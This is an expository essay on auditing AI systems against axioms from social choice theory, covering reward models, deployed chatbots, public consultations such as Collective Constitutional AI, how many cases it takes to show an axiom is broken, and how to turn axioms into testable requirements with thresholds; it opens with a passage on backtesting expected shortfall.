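Expected shortfall does not, and one of the loans above shows why. Its expected shortfall is €80 million, the same as that of a certain loss of €80 million. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two the bank faces, the expected penalty for any forecast made before the toss is the average of its expected penalties in the two cases. A penalty formula that made €80 million the best forecast in each case would therefore also make it the best forecast before the toss. But the worst 1% of cases then consists of 0.4 percentage points with a loss of €100 million and 0.6 with a loss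 of €80 million, so the true expected shortfall is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 80 = €88 million. No formula can make the correct forecast the best one in all three situations.

*On the Measurement of Economic Tail Risk* (2014) concludes that expected shortfall cannot be backtested by comparing penalties. But it also says that elicitability matters for comparing several models, not for validating one. A supervisor often wants to know only whether a particular bank's forecasts are sound, so the lack of a suitable penalty formula may not matter much.

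The problem also has workarounds. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (2015) reports that a formula can score the two forecasts as a pair. The coin-toss argument then no longer works, because the loan has a value-at-risk of 0 and the certain loss has one of 80. *What is the best risk measure in practice* suggests first estimating the cutoff, then treating the average loss beyond it as an ordinary mean. *Multinomial VaR Backtests* instead tests value-at-risk at several levels at once, which approximates a test of expected shortfall.

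The missing data may be a bigger practical obstacle than the missing formula. According to *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting* (2018), most proposed tests need information beyond the expected shortfall forecast, and banks did not have to report that information to regulators. A supervisor can check expected shortfall, but needs more evidence than a daily forecast and a daily loss.

### What AI auditors may lack

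Both cases began with a known rule. Germany's seat formula was in a statute, so a hobbyist could remove 5,000 votes and recalculate the seats. The two-loan example needs only the definition of value-at-risk, not data from any bank. A chatbot trained on people's judgments has no comparable formula. To find out how it would behave if 5,000 of those judgments had been different, an auditor might have to get the developer to retrain the model. Training usually involves some randomness, so a change in the chatbot's behaviour might not be due to the different judgments.

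The inputs were also on record. Election officials published vote totals for every state, and banks can compare each day's forecast with that day's result. An AI developer may have kept the judgments it used in training, but an outside auditor often cannot see them, and for many of a chatbot's everyday decisions no set of judgments exists.

The biggest difference may be legal authority. Germany's constitutional court had the authority to decide what "equal" elections require, and bank regulators can prescribe a measure of risk. An AI auditor has no such authority to choose monotonicity over another axiom, and under the EU's platform rules could not substitute it for the company's own benchmark. A legislature or standards body would first have to adopt the axiom and preferably specify how many violations it will tolerate. Even though the formula and vote counts were public, the German ruling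 came 14 years after Meyer's calculation, and the 2013 law came five years after that.

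## Which part of an AI system could an axiom from voting theory govern?

An axiom from voting theory needs a rule, voters and options. A statute specified all three in the German case, but none does so for a chatbot, so an auditor has to decide what plays each role before testing. The auditor could plausibly examine the reward model that guides training, the deployed system, or the procedure by which a provider consults the public. In a variant for reward models, written principles replace people as the voters.

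| Rule | Voters | Options | Do the records exist today? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward model | People who compare answers | Answers to a prompt | Partly, inside the company |
| Reward model, with principles as voters | Written principles, such as honesty | Answers to a prompt | Partly, but one verdict may cover several principles |
| Deployed system | Everyone the system affects | All possible answers | Mostly not |
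| Public consultation | The people consulted | Draft principles, datasets or targets | Yes, for a few published exercises |

### The reward model

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, who are usually paid, see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer then trains a reward model to score answers so that the scores predict the annotators' choices, and trains the chatbot further to favour answers with high scores.

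Suppose Ana prefers a reply that tells the tenant to fight the eviction, and Ben prefers one that recommends negotiating. The reward model gives each reply one score, so training has to combine their conflicting preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit aggregation. Standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a single true answer.

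That assumption is reasonable for some questions. Annotators who disagree about the length of a notice period can't all be right, because the question has a right answer. But Ana and Ben may value different things. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, argues that axioms suit disagreements about values better than a search for the truth does.

To test for Pareto optimality, an auditor would need to know which annotator preferred which answer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe a basic version of RLHF in which only one person evaluates each set of answers. A single annotator's preferences are trivially unanimous, so the axiom would make each annotator a dictator over the prompts they happened to get. The paper proposes giving each prompt to a jury, which would produce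 a small preference profile for every prompt, and combining the jurors' rankings with an explicit voting rule.

According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers keep only the majority verdict when several people judge the same pair. A 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote then look identical in the training data, although Pareto optimality applies only to the first. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) cites recent calls to collect preferences by individual or group instead of pooling them anonymously. That change would also help auditors.

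Even complete records might describe the wrong people. Developers have recruited annotators through platforms such as Mechanical Turk, and those annotators may have little in common with the tenants who will use the charity's chatbot.

The finished chatbot can also favour different answers from its reward model. In an idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^(β × score gap), where β sets how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers. Suppose everyone prefers A, and the reward model correctly scores it 0.1 higher. If β is 10, the odds rise by a factor of about 2.7. But if the chatbot originally gave B 99 times for every A, it will still give B about 97% of the time, so users will hardly notice that the reward model matches their unanimous preference.

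### Principles as voters

The voters can be criteria rather than people. Conitzer and colleagues point out that philosophers of science have treated theoretical virtues as voters that rank theories, and that ethical principles could rank a chatbot's answers in the same way.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, model this mathematically by representing each answer as a point in space and each principle as a direction. An answer further in the "honesty" direction counts as more honest. Pareto optimality then means that an answer must get a higher reward than another if the first is more helpful, more honest and more harmless. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that several types of reward model can violate even this requirement.

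They think the axiom is more realistic with a few principles than with many annotators, because a large group will rarely agree unanimously on a comparison. Even if the verdicts from three principles were random, all three would match on about one comparison in four, so an auditor would have far more cases to test than with a large group.

The records would have to contain a separate verdict under each principle for each pair of answers. Constitutional AI, a method in which a model compares answers using a written list of principles, doesn't necessarily produce these. Conitzer and colleagues describe a process in which the judging model is given a set of principles and two answers, and the developer records one probability that the first answer is better. That number doesn't show whether honesty and helpfulness favored the same answer. They suggest that human respondents could instead justify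 each ranking separately under each principle, which would let a developer train a separate scorer for each principle.

An auditor could also ask a model to judge honesty alone, but a different model might judge differently. Even a perfect result would not show that tenants approve of the replies. They have no vote, so all the principles might favour a reply that every tenant dislikes. Anonymity also becomes hard to defend, since it would forbid the provider from giving honesty more weight than helpfulness.

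### The deployed system

An auditor could skip the training process and treat the finished system as the voting rule. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, write this as

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y.

f is the AI system, X is the input, P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of n stakeholders, and Y is the output. For a fixed X, the stakeholders are the voters and the possible outputs are the candidates. The provider is not a stakeholder in this model because it chooses f.

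Their example is a chatbot that helps secondary school students choose a university programme. Education authorities want it to cover public and private institutions (P₁). Parents' associations want it to include scholarships and admission requirements (P₂). Eight educational institutions each want their own agenda featured prominently (P₃ to P₁₀). A student who likes video games asks what to study, and the chatbot lists the country's top three computer science degrees.

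Suppose it could have given the same list with scholarships and admission requirements added. The parents would prefer that answer, and the authorities and institutions would presumably be indifferent. The original answer then violates the version of the Pareto axiom that Bachmann and colleagues use, under which an output is unacceptable if another possible output is better for one stakeholder and worse for none. It doesn't violate the weaker version, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers the alternative.

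The students are missing from the list of stakeholders. They supply X, but nobody has recorded a P for them. The chatbot could therefore satisfy every stakeholder on the list and still give its users poor advice.

Some complaints can only be assessed over many answers. No list of three can include all eight institutions, but an institution that offers suitable programmes should appear eventually. If the chatbot picked three of the eight at random each time, a particular institution would be missing from ten answers in a row less than 1% of the time. An auditor would need a log of inputs, preferences and outputs over time to check whether a suitable institution is being left out.

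Today's systems rarely have such records because they rarely have the inputs. Bachmann and colleagues observe that many AI systems ignore stakeholders' preferences or offer no way to submit them. They suggest this may be more extreme than a dictatorship, where at least one voter's preferences count.

A system that ignores stakeholders' preferences, so that f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) is always f(X), still satisfies some axioms. It satisfies anonymity because it treats all stakeholders equally, and participation because nobody can do worse by submitting a preference that has no effect. Before testing either axiom, an auditor should therefore check that stakeholders' preferences can change the output. This takes some care because most chatbots vary their answers at random even when the preferences stay the same.

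Where preferences do exist, each may be only a sentence long, as in the university example. Someone still has to infer which of two long answers the parents' associations would prefer. Bachmann and colleagues expect a reward model or similar method to do this, so the auditor's profile would be partly a prediction.

They suggest that their framework could lead to formal audit metrics, such as how often a system violates an axiom, that fit into existing regulation. They don't test this on a real system, and they list incorporating axioms into audit frameworks as future work.

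### Public consultations

Providers also make collective decisions long before a chatbot answers anyone. Bachmann and colleagues identify choices on which the public could have a say, including those about training data, objectives and principles. For instance, New York's law on hiring tools sets no minimum impact ratio, so stakeholders could set one. If five groups propose 0.6, 0.75, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, the median is 0.8. The group that wants 0.6 can't lower the median by asking for 0.2 instead, although this would lower the average from 0.77 to 0.69.

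The best-documented consultation is probably the one by Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, and the AI developer Anthropic asked 1,002 US adults what principles a chatbot should follow. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar opinions, and each statement got a score:

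score = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees.

The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles. This put the cut-off score at about 0.723.

Suppose group 1 has 700 people and group 2 has 300.

| | Group 1 agrees | Group 2 agrees | Everyone | Score | Included? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
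| Statement A | 98% | 70% | 89.6% | 0.686 | No |
| Statement B | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 | Yes |

More people support A, but B gets in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which seems only partly right. The score protects a minority if the software identifies it as a group. But suppose two groups have 500 people each, and 50 people in one of them reject a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and passes easily.

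This is the closest an AI auditor can currently get to the German hobbyist's position. The rule is explicit, and Huang and colleagues published the anonymised votes with the code. Anyone can delete one participant's votes, recalculate the groups and scores, and check whether that participant would have got a better result by not voting.

However, the formula does not cover the whole procedure. Moderators removed or rewrote statements, leaving 275. The researchers then split statements into separate ideas and merged similar ones by hand, so no participant voted on the wording of some final principles. They also had no direct measure of how closely the resulting chatbot followed its principles. Bachmann and colleagues criticise the process for offering no formal guarantees. They would treat it as an election with several winners, for which social choice theorists have studied many rules and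 axioms.

Good voting data is not enough to apply a voting axiom if the rule for turning votes into decisions is unclear. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts. According to OpenAI's alignment blog, they also rated six criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10 and could add their own. Researchers and an AI model turned this feedback into proposed changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. Internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. OpenAI released the dataset, but no formula connects the rankings to the reviewers' decisions. An auditor could look for decisions that overrode a unanimous ranking, but couldn't rerun the reviewers' discussion.

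Records of this kind also go out of date. According to OpenAI's *democratic inputs to ai grant program update*, many teams it funded to experiment with public input found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. An auditor would need to know when the provider collected the preferences and how long it intended to rely on them.

Consultations like these are exceptions, and most providers have no public vote to audit. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that employees write most of the documents that set out AI models' values, with some outside consultation. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents of this kind that guide training.

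### Is combining preferences enough?

Conitzer and colleagues make the general case for using social choice theory. They expect it to produce fairer systems, because more people would have a say, and wider acceptance of the result. They also expect better answers to factual questions, because a diverse group is less likely to miss something important. These are arguments rather than findings, but developers who train on many people's judgments are already combining preferences, and the theory at least helps them see how they are doing it.

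An older objection is that "the public's view" doesn't exist until somebody chooses how to calculate it. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers must first decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. They can't leave those decisions to the AI. An example from Conitzer and colleagues shows how much the last decision can matter. There are 23 voters:

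| Number of voters | 4 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First choice | A | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | B | A | B | A |

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
- Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11.
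- Ranked pairs looks at head-to-head votes. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so it drops the narrowest of these results, A's win over B. B wins.

All three methods have serious defenders, and each picks a different winner. So an auditor can certify that a named procedure satisfies a named axiom for a specified group of people, but not that a chatbot "reflects the public's preferences".

Others object that legitimacy requires more than any formula for combining preferences. People may also need to hear arguments before they vote and be able to challenge decisions afterwards. Bachmann and colleagues accept this and say they don't mean to reduce democratic government to adding up preferences.

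In OpenAI's consultation, participants judged individual answers without weighing wider effects, such as whether a permissive rule would allow large-scale political manipulation, while OpenAI's reviewers did consider such risks. Suppose every participant had preferred a permissive answer and the reviewers had rejected it because of those risks. The rejection would override a unanimous preference, but it might still be right. A criterion for consultations should probably let a provider do this if it publishes its reasons, and require the auditor to report both the override and the explanation.

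## How many observations does it take to show that an axiom is broken?

A single record in which everyone preferred A and the system chose B is enough to show that the system overrode a unanimous preference. Favouritism takes more evidence, because one outcome that suits a particular person is weak evidence of how the system treats that person in general. Endriss and Schmidtlein express this difference as an axiom's dimensionality, the smallest number of cases that is always enough to show a violation.

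Their definition compares the audited system with every rule that satisfies the axiom. Applied to the same profile, those rules produce a set of outcomes, and if the system's outcome is not in that set, the system breaks the axiom. If every rule that breaks the axiom can be detected this way on some profile, the axiom has dimensionality 1. Otherwise, the test compares pairs of outcomes from two profiles, then triples from three, and so on. The dimensionality is the smallest number of profiles with which every violating rule can be detected.

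In the opening example, the tenants Ana and Ben rank the charity's drafts A, B, C, and Chloe ranks them C, A, B. There are seven possible outcomes, since one, two or all three drafts can win. Rules that satisfy Pareto optimality can produce only A, C, or a tie between A and C, so a single win for B, even in a tie, proves a breach. Condorcet consistency allows only A. But rules that satisfy neutrality can produce any of the seven outcomes, for this profile or any other, so no single case can prove a breach of neutrality.

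A single case proves that an axiom was broken only if the record of the case is correct. If someone has to infer the preferences of five stakeholders, gets each one right 95% of the time, and makes independent errors, all five will be right only about 77% of the time.

### Comparing two cases

Anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness all have dimensionality 2. Suppose the charity's system picks the draft with the most first places but secretly counts Ana's first choice twice.

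| | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case 1 | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, A, B | A |
| Case 2 | B, A, C | A, B, C | C, A, B | B |

The two cases contain the same three rankings and differ only in who submitted them. A rule that treats everyone alike could produce either outcome, but not both, so together the cases prove a breach of anonymity.

To test neutrality, the auditor swaps the drafts' labels instead. Suppose the system counts each person's first choice and breaks ties alphabetically. In case 1, each draft has one first place, so A wins. If A and B trade places in every ranking, each draft still has one first place and A wins again, although neutrality requires B to win.

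*Positive responsiveness* means that if an option is winning, even in a tie, and one voter moves it up without changing anything else, it must become the only winner. Counting first places without a tie-break fails this, because Case 1 is then a three-way tie and stays one if Chloe moves B from third place to second. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) uses a weaker version that applies only when a voter moves the option from last place to first. Counting first places passes that version, so the result here also depends on which version is used.

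An ordinary log rarely contains suitable pairs of cases. For the tenants' original profile, only two of the other 215 possible profiles contain the same rankings in a different order. The auditor will therefore usually have to submit the second case.

With a chatbot, two outcomes may differ only by chance. In the mathematical model in *Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025), the input can include the random draws. An auditor who can fix those draws can compare cases under the same ones. Otherwise, the auditor has to run each case many times and compare how often each outcome occurs.

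### Three cases, or all of them

Endriss and Schmidtlein know of only one common voting axiom with dimensionality 3. *Reinforcement* means that if two separate groups of voters choose the same winner, that option should also win when the groups vote together. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its votes, breaks this axiom. Suppose tenants in the north and south of a city vote on the drafts:

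| | First choice A | First choice B | First choice C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | 4 | 6 | 3 (second choice A) | C goes out, A beats B by 7 to 6 |
| South | 4 | 3 (second choice A) | 6 | B goes out, A beats C by 7 to 6 |
| Everyone | 8 | 9 | 9 | A goes out first |

Any two of these results are compatible with reinforcement. The auditor needs all three.

*Nondictatorship* means that there is no voter whose first choice always wins alone. To prove that Ana is a dictator, an auditor has to see her first choice win alone in all 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, because after 215 such results the system might still select Ben's first choice in the last one. To show only that Ana can always force draft A through, the auditor needs to check just the 72 profiles in which she ranks A first.

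Careful wording can also reduce the number. The economist Amartya Sen proposed an axiom called liberalism, under which each person controls the choice between some pair of options. Ana might decide, for example, whether a letter about her eviction mentions her illness. If the requirement names that pair, one letter that mentions the illness against her wishes proves a breach. If it only promises her control over some pair, the auditor has to find a counterexample for every pair, which takes up to three cases with three options. (Endriss and Schmidtlein say this version has maximal dimensionality, but that seems to be the number of cases needed to confirm it, not to refute it.)

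These numbers make an older distinction precise. In a 1973 book, Peter Fishburn separated *intraprofile* axioms, which restrict the outcome one profile at a time, from *interprofile* axioms, which restrict how the outcomes of different profiles relate. He put axioms like nondictatorship, which demand that a certain kind of profile exist, in a separate class. He described these classes only informally. Endriss and Schmidtlein observe that standard intraprofile axioms have dimensionality 1 and standard interprofile axioms have a small dimensionality above 1, though it is possible to invent unusual axioms that don't fit this pattern.

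The distinction mostly affects what an auditor asks the provider for. A log of profiles and outcomes may be enough to test an intraprofile axiom, but testing an interprofile axiom usually takes experiments.

### Finding a violation, and failing to find one

Dimensionality counts the cases needed to show a violation, but not the work of finding them. Endriss and Schmidtlein's version of Pareto optimality has dimensionality 1, yet how long a violation takes to find depends on the rule being audited. The compromise rule, under which the draft with the most middle places wins, breaks the axiom in 78 of the 216 profiles, so an auditor who drew profiles at random would probably find a violation within two tries. Another rule counts first places, except that C wins when all three tenants rank the drafts A, B, C. It breaks the axiom in only one profile, which would take 216 random draws on average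 to find.

The length of the search also depends on which preference profiles tend to occur. *What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) proposes measuring how often rules for electing committees violate axioms under different distributions of preferences.

Failing to find a violation does not prove compliance. To confirm that a rule satisfies Pareto optimality, an auditor has to check every profile in which everyone agrees about some pair of options. With three voters and three options there are 114 of these, which is manageable. With ten voters and four options there are about 63 trillion profiles in all, and running the rule on a thousand per second would take about 2,000 years. In practice auditors have to sample, and the right sample size depends on the violation rate the requirement allows.

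In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024) trained small neural networks to imitate voting rules, then tested each axiom on 400 profiles to which it applied. For anonymity and neutrality, they also tried 50 rearrangements of each profile. One network, which had learned to count first places, picked the right winners about 95% of the time but satisfied neutrality on only about 80% of the profiles. A single mismatch among the 50 rearrangements was enough to fail a profile.

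Each of those failures is conclusive. The networks trained in this way never broke Pareto optimality in the samples, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a violation elsewhere. A perfect score on anonymity wouldn't have proved that the axiom holds either, since 55 voters can appear in about 10⁷³ different orders. Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that swaps of two voters are enough to define anonymity, which cuts this to 1,485 comparisons per profile. However, the swaps then have to leave the outcome unchanged in every profile, not just the sampled ones.

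The other way to confirm an axiom is to know the rule and prove that it complies. One of Hornischer and Terzopoulou's networks first turns each voter's ranking into a list of numbers and averages the lists. An average does not depend on the order of its inputs, so this network satisfies anonymity by design and does not need to be tested for it.

An axiom is usually easier to refute than to confirm, but nondictatorship is the opposite. B wins under the compromise rule even though none of the three tenants ranked it first, which proves that none of them is a dictator. An auditor can therefore confirm nondictatorship with one case, but would need all 216 to refute it.

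### May's theorem

Adding axioms can make a violation easier to exhibit. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, when there are only two options, majority rule is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality and positive responsiveness. Holliday and Pacuit give a short proof, which is easy to follow with five voters:

1. Suppose three voters prefer A and two prefer B, but B wins, alone or in a tie.
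2. By neutrality and anonymity, A must be among the winners whenever three voters prefer B and two prefer A.
3. Now let one of A's three supporters switch to B. B was already winning and has gained support, so by positive responsiveness it must win alone.
4. But three voters now prefer B and two prefer A, so by step 2 A must be among the winners. This is a contradiction, so B cannot have won in step 1.

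The same argument works for any majority. If the voters split evenly, anonymity and neutrality force a tie.

Each of the three axioms has dimensionality 2, but Endriss and Schmidtlein point out that together they have dimensionality 1. Only majority rule satisfies all three, so an auditor can compare any outcome with the majority's choice. If three of five people preferred A and the system chose B, at least one axiom has failed, but that record does not show which one. The system might favour B, count one person's vote several times or respond to support in the wrong direction.

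With three options, these axioms no longer single out one rule. Holliday and Pacuit add several more, including one against "spoilers", which are losing options whose presence keeps another option from winning. Apart from ties, their axioms single out Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. In the earlier 23-voter example, where three methods picked three different winners, A's worst defeat is by seven votes, C's by three and B's by one, so B wins. People who reject one of the extra axioms can still defend another method.

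### Checking the rule instead of its properties

Endriss and Schmidtlein's result suggests, though they do not write about audits, that a requirement naming the exact rule can be easier to check than one naming its properties. An auditor who has the profile can recompute the outcome, so every record tests the requirement and one mismatch proves a breach. By contrast, 102 of the 216 profiles cannot test Pareto optimality because the tenants don't all agree about any pair.

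| Requirement | Dimensionality | Evidence of a breach | Cases needed to confirm compliance (three voters, three options) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pareto optimality | 1 | An option wins although everyone prefers another | 114 |
| Condorcet consistency | 1 | An option beats every other head-to-head but does not win alone | 204 |
| Anonymity | 2 | The same rankings, submitted by different people, give different outcomes | 210 |
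| Neutrality | 2 | The labels swap but the outcome does not swap with them | 216 |
| Positive responsiveness | 2 | A winning option moves up in one ranking but does not win alone | Up to 216 |
| Reinforcement | 3 | Two groups choose the same winner but reject it when they vote together | Up to 342, including cases with one or two voters |
| Nondictatorship | 216, the number of profiles | One voter's first choice wins alone in every profile | Sometimes 1 |
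| A fully specified rule | 1 | The outcome differs from the recomputed one | 216 |

A matching outcome proves much less than a mismatch. Abramowitz and Mattei stress that a profile and an outcome can show whether the outcome fits a rule, but not whether anyone used that rule. In the 23-voter example, C wins under both the Borda count and Black's rule, which uses the Borda count only when no option beats all the others head-to-head. A provider could use Black's rule, claim it used the Borda count, and pass the check on that record. The audit report should therefore say that the outcomes checked were consistent with the rule, not that the system follows it.

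The named rule can also be a bad one, like the compromise rule, so somebody should check it against the axioms before it becomes a requirement. For a simple rule, this can be done once, with a computer-checked proof. *Automated Verification for Functional and Relational Properties of Voting Rules* (Beckert, Bormer and colleagues, 2016) proves interprofile properties, which relate a rule's results on different sets of votes, by coupling several evaluations of the rule. Its case study verifies that plurality voting, which counts first places, satisfies anonymity. *Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (Büttner, Dießl and colleagues, 2025) implements four voting methods, including the Borda count and instant runoff, and formally verifies key correctness properties of each.

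This approach suits public consultations with published votes and an explicit formula. It doesn't work for a reward model, because the trained network is the only complete statement of the rule. Rerunning the network would reproduce its scores whether or not they are consistent with anyone's preferences, so the auditor still has to test the rule's properties.

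## How does an axiom become a requirement with a test and a threshold?

A reward model is a good place to start, because it gives every answer a score and an auditor can compare two scores without interpreting either. If principles act as the voters, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's model, Pareto optimality could become this requirement:

> When judges for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness all prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model must score A higher in at least 99% of cases, at 95% confidence.

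Two auditors could still apply that sentence and reach opposite verdicts. One might ask lawyers to judge honesty while the other uses an AI model, or one might test everyday questions and the other emergencies. To prevent this, somebody has to specify the object, the voters, the test cases, what counts as a violation, the tolerance and confidence level, the evidence, and what happens after a failure. None of the main audit regimes has a procedure for this, so auditors would have to borrow from alignment research and reliability engineering.

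### The object and the voters

The object should be one identifiable version of one component. Providers retrain their reward models, so a report that names only "the reward model" may soon describe one no longer in use. The auditor can record a digital fingerprint of the weights file so that anyone with access to the file can later check whether it has changed.

The requirement has to specify who the voters are (trained people or a particular AI model), what question each voter answers, and whether a voter may declare a tie. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a question about a named principle, such as which answer is more harmful, is clearer than asking which answer is better. It also leaves less room for personal tastes, such as a liking for flattery.

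### Who picks the test cases?

Suppose the housing charity's reward model gets 0.2% of unanimous pairs wrong on everyday questions and 10% wrong on eviction emergencies. If emergencies make up 5% of the test, the overall violation rate is 0.69%, which is within the 1% tolerance. If they make up half of it, the rate is 5.1%, which exceeds the tolerance. Whoever chooses the share of emergencies in the test can therefore decide whether the model passes.

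The mix can also affect comparisons between training methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) compared simple reward models trained in the usual way with ones trained by the paper's own method, using simulations with 11 voters and 50 answers. The usual method produced more violations, and the gap widened as the voters' preferences became more diverse.

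Some violations may appear only in unusual pairs of answers. In one of Hollender and Kraiczy's counterexamples, the voters agree about only one pair, and its two answers are almost identical. An auditor who tests only clearly different answers would miss this violation, but one who tests mostly near-duplicates might fail a reward model over differences that no tenant would notice.

Test cases from the provider's training data are convenient, but they would probably overstate how well the reward model performs. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that common kinds of comparison can have more influence on training, so a reward model is probably most accurate on those. A random sample of real use seems better, perhaps with a separate requirement for emergencies. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how much such guarantees should depend on which comparisons are common.

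Neither the provider, which has an interest in the choice, nor the auditor, which has no special authority, should make it alone. Bachmann and colleagues want stakeholders to agree on metrics and thresholds before development begins, and suggest that a deliberative council with expert advice could decide how much weight each group gets. The council could also set the mix of topics. The auditor would then draw the cases and keep them secret until the test, since a provider that knew them could train on them.

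### From axioms to violation rates

Bachmann and colleagues propose counting how often a system violates an axiom, because they think it unreasonable to demand perfect compliance from systems as complex and random as today's AI. Even established voting rules satisfy some basic axioms only most of the time.

For participation, the auditor runs the system with everyone's preferences, then once more for each stakeholder with that stakeholder's preferences left out. Writing ⪰ᵢ for "at least as good for stakeholder i", the axiom requires

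f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ⪰ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ).

The two sides of the formula printed in the paper are reversed, which contradicts the paper's explanation that taking part must never be a disadvantage. An auditor who copied the formula would record a violation whenever taking part helped somebody.

With 200 inputs and ten stakeholders, this test takes 2,200 runs and yields 2,000 comparisons. If 30 comparisons show a violation, the overall violation rate is 1.5%. But if all 30 concern the same stakeholder, taking part leaves that stakeholder worse off on 15% of the inputs. The requirement should therefore limit each stakeholder's violation rate as well as the average.

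Pareto optimality is harder to test on a chatbot, because nobody can compare an answer with every other answer the chatbot could have given. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that the auditor sample alternatives and count how often an alternative is better for some stakeholder and worse for none. The sample may miss improvements even if there are many, so they also suggest that stakeholders propose alternatives.

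The measured violation rate depends heavily on what the auditor counts. Suppose every answer the chatbot gives breaks the axiom because a better alternative exists, but only 2% of the sampled alternatives are better. An auditor who counts pairs of answers would find a violation rate of 2%. An auditor who tries 50 alternatives per answer and counts the answers with at least one better alternative would find a rate of about 64%.

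The second test, which they consider more practical, compares the system's answer with the stakeholders' preferences, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ), to its answer without them, f(X). The system fails if the stakeholders prefer f(X), because consulting them has made things worse. The test needs only two runs per input, but it considers only one alternative. For example, the chatbot that advises students on university courses passes if it lists the same three degrees with or without the stakeholders' preferences, even though adding scholarships would please the parents' associations and harm nobody.

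The reward model is easier to test because the auditor chooses both answers, but the requirement must still specify the denominator of the failure rate. If the judges all agree on 300 of 1,200 pairs and the reward model gets 6 of those wrong, it fails on 2% of the unanimous pairs but only 0.5% of all pairs. Nasipuri and colleagues divide by the unanimous pairs, which makes more sense because the axiom applies only to them.

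### Outputs that vary at random

A reward model normally gives the same answer the same score every time, but a chatbot's answers vary. Suppose the university chatbot ignores the preferences of the parents' associations and mentions scholarships in half of its answers at random. In a quarter of the participation comparisons, it will mention scholarships only in the run without the associations' preferences, and so will seem to punish the parents for taking part. Repeating both runs many times would show that the preferences have no effect.

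A tolerance of 1% is also ambiguous when outputs vary. It could mean that every prompt goes wrong in 1% of runs, or that one prompt in a hundred goes wrong every time. The second is worse for the people who send that prompt, and easier to miss. An auditor who runs 30 prompts ten times each has a 74% chance of including no bad prompts, and the 300 clean runs will then look like strong evidence of compliance. Running 300 different prompts once each would reduce the chance of missing them all to 5%.

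### Requirements that a system can meet emptily

A chatbot that ignores everyone satisfies anonymity and participation. It also passes the comparison of answers with and without stakeholders' preferences, once the auditor has allowed for randomness. Bachmann and colleagues present participation as a first step towards giving every stakeholder real influence, but it only rules out harmful influence. A second requirement has to demand that preferences have some effect. For example, if scholarships appear in only 50% of relevant answers when the parents' associations don't ask for them, the requirement could be that they appear in at least 80% when the associations do.

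A reward model can also satisfy Pareto optimality on every pair by giving every answer the same score, if the test only forbids scoring the worse answer above the better one. Nasipuri and colleagues prevent this by requiring the better answer to score higher by a minimum margin. They also cap the values of the model's parameters, because a provider could otherwise multiply all the scores by 1,000 and meet any margin without changing the rankings. Instead of capping the parameters, an auditor could express the margin as a fraction of the typical spread of scores.

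A single case can void a whole requirement. For example, an axiom might require the reward model to agree with the majority on every pair, provided that the majority's preferences form a consistent ranking. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no ranking can agree with all of them, so the axiom no longer requires anything, even for pairs outside the cycle. Nasipuri and colleagues drop enough majority preferences to break the cycles, then enforce the rest.

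A provider could get a similar result with Pareto optimality by adding a judge. If a fourth judge evaluates brevity and nearly always disagrees with the helpfulness judge, almost no unanimous pairs will be left to get wrong. The requirement should therefore fix the list of judges and set a minimum number of unanimous pairs. If the auditor cannot find that many, the result should be "no conclusion" rather than a pass.

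### Judging the outcome or the rule

In *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) describe a decision by its profile, rule and outcome, and treat an axiom as a property of the whole decision. They use this to explain why "the outcome must be Pareto-optimal" and "the rule must be Pareto-efficient" are different requirements, though they sound alike. An auditor can check the first from the profile and the outcome, but needs to know the rule to check the second.

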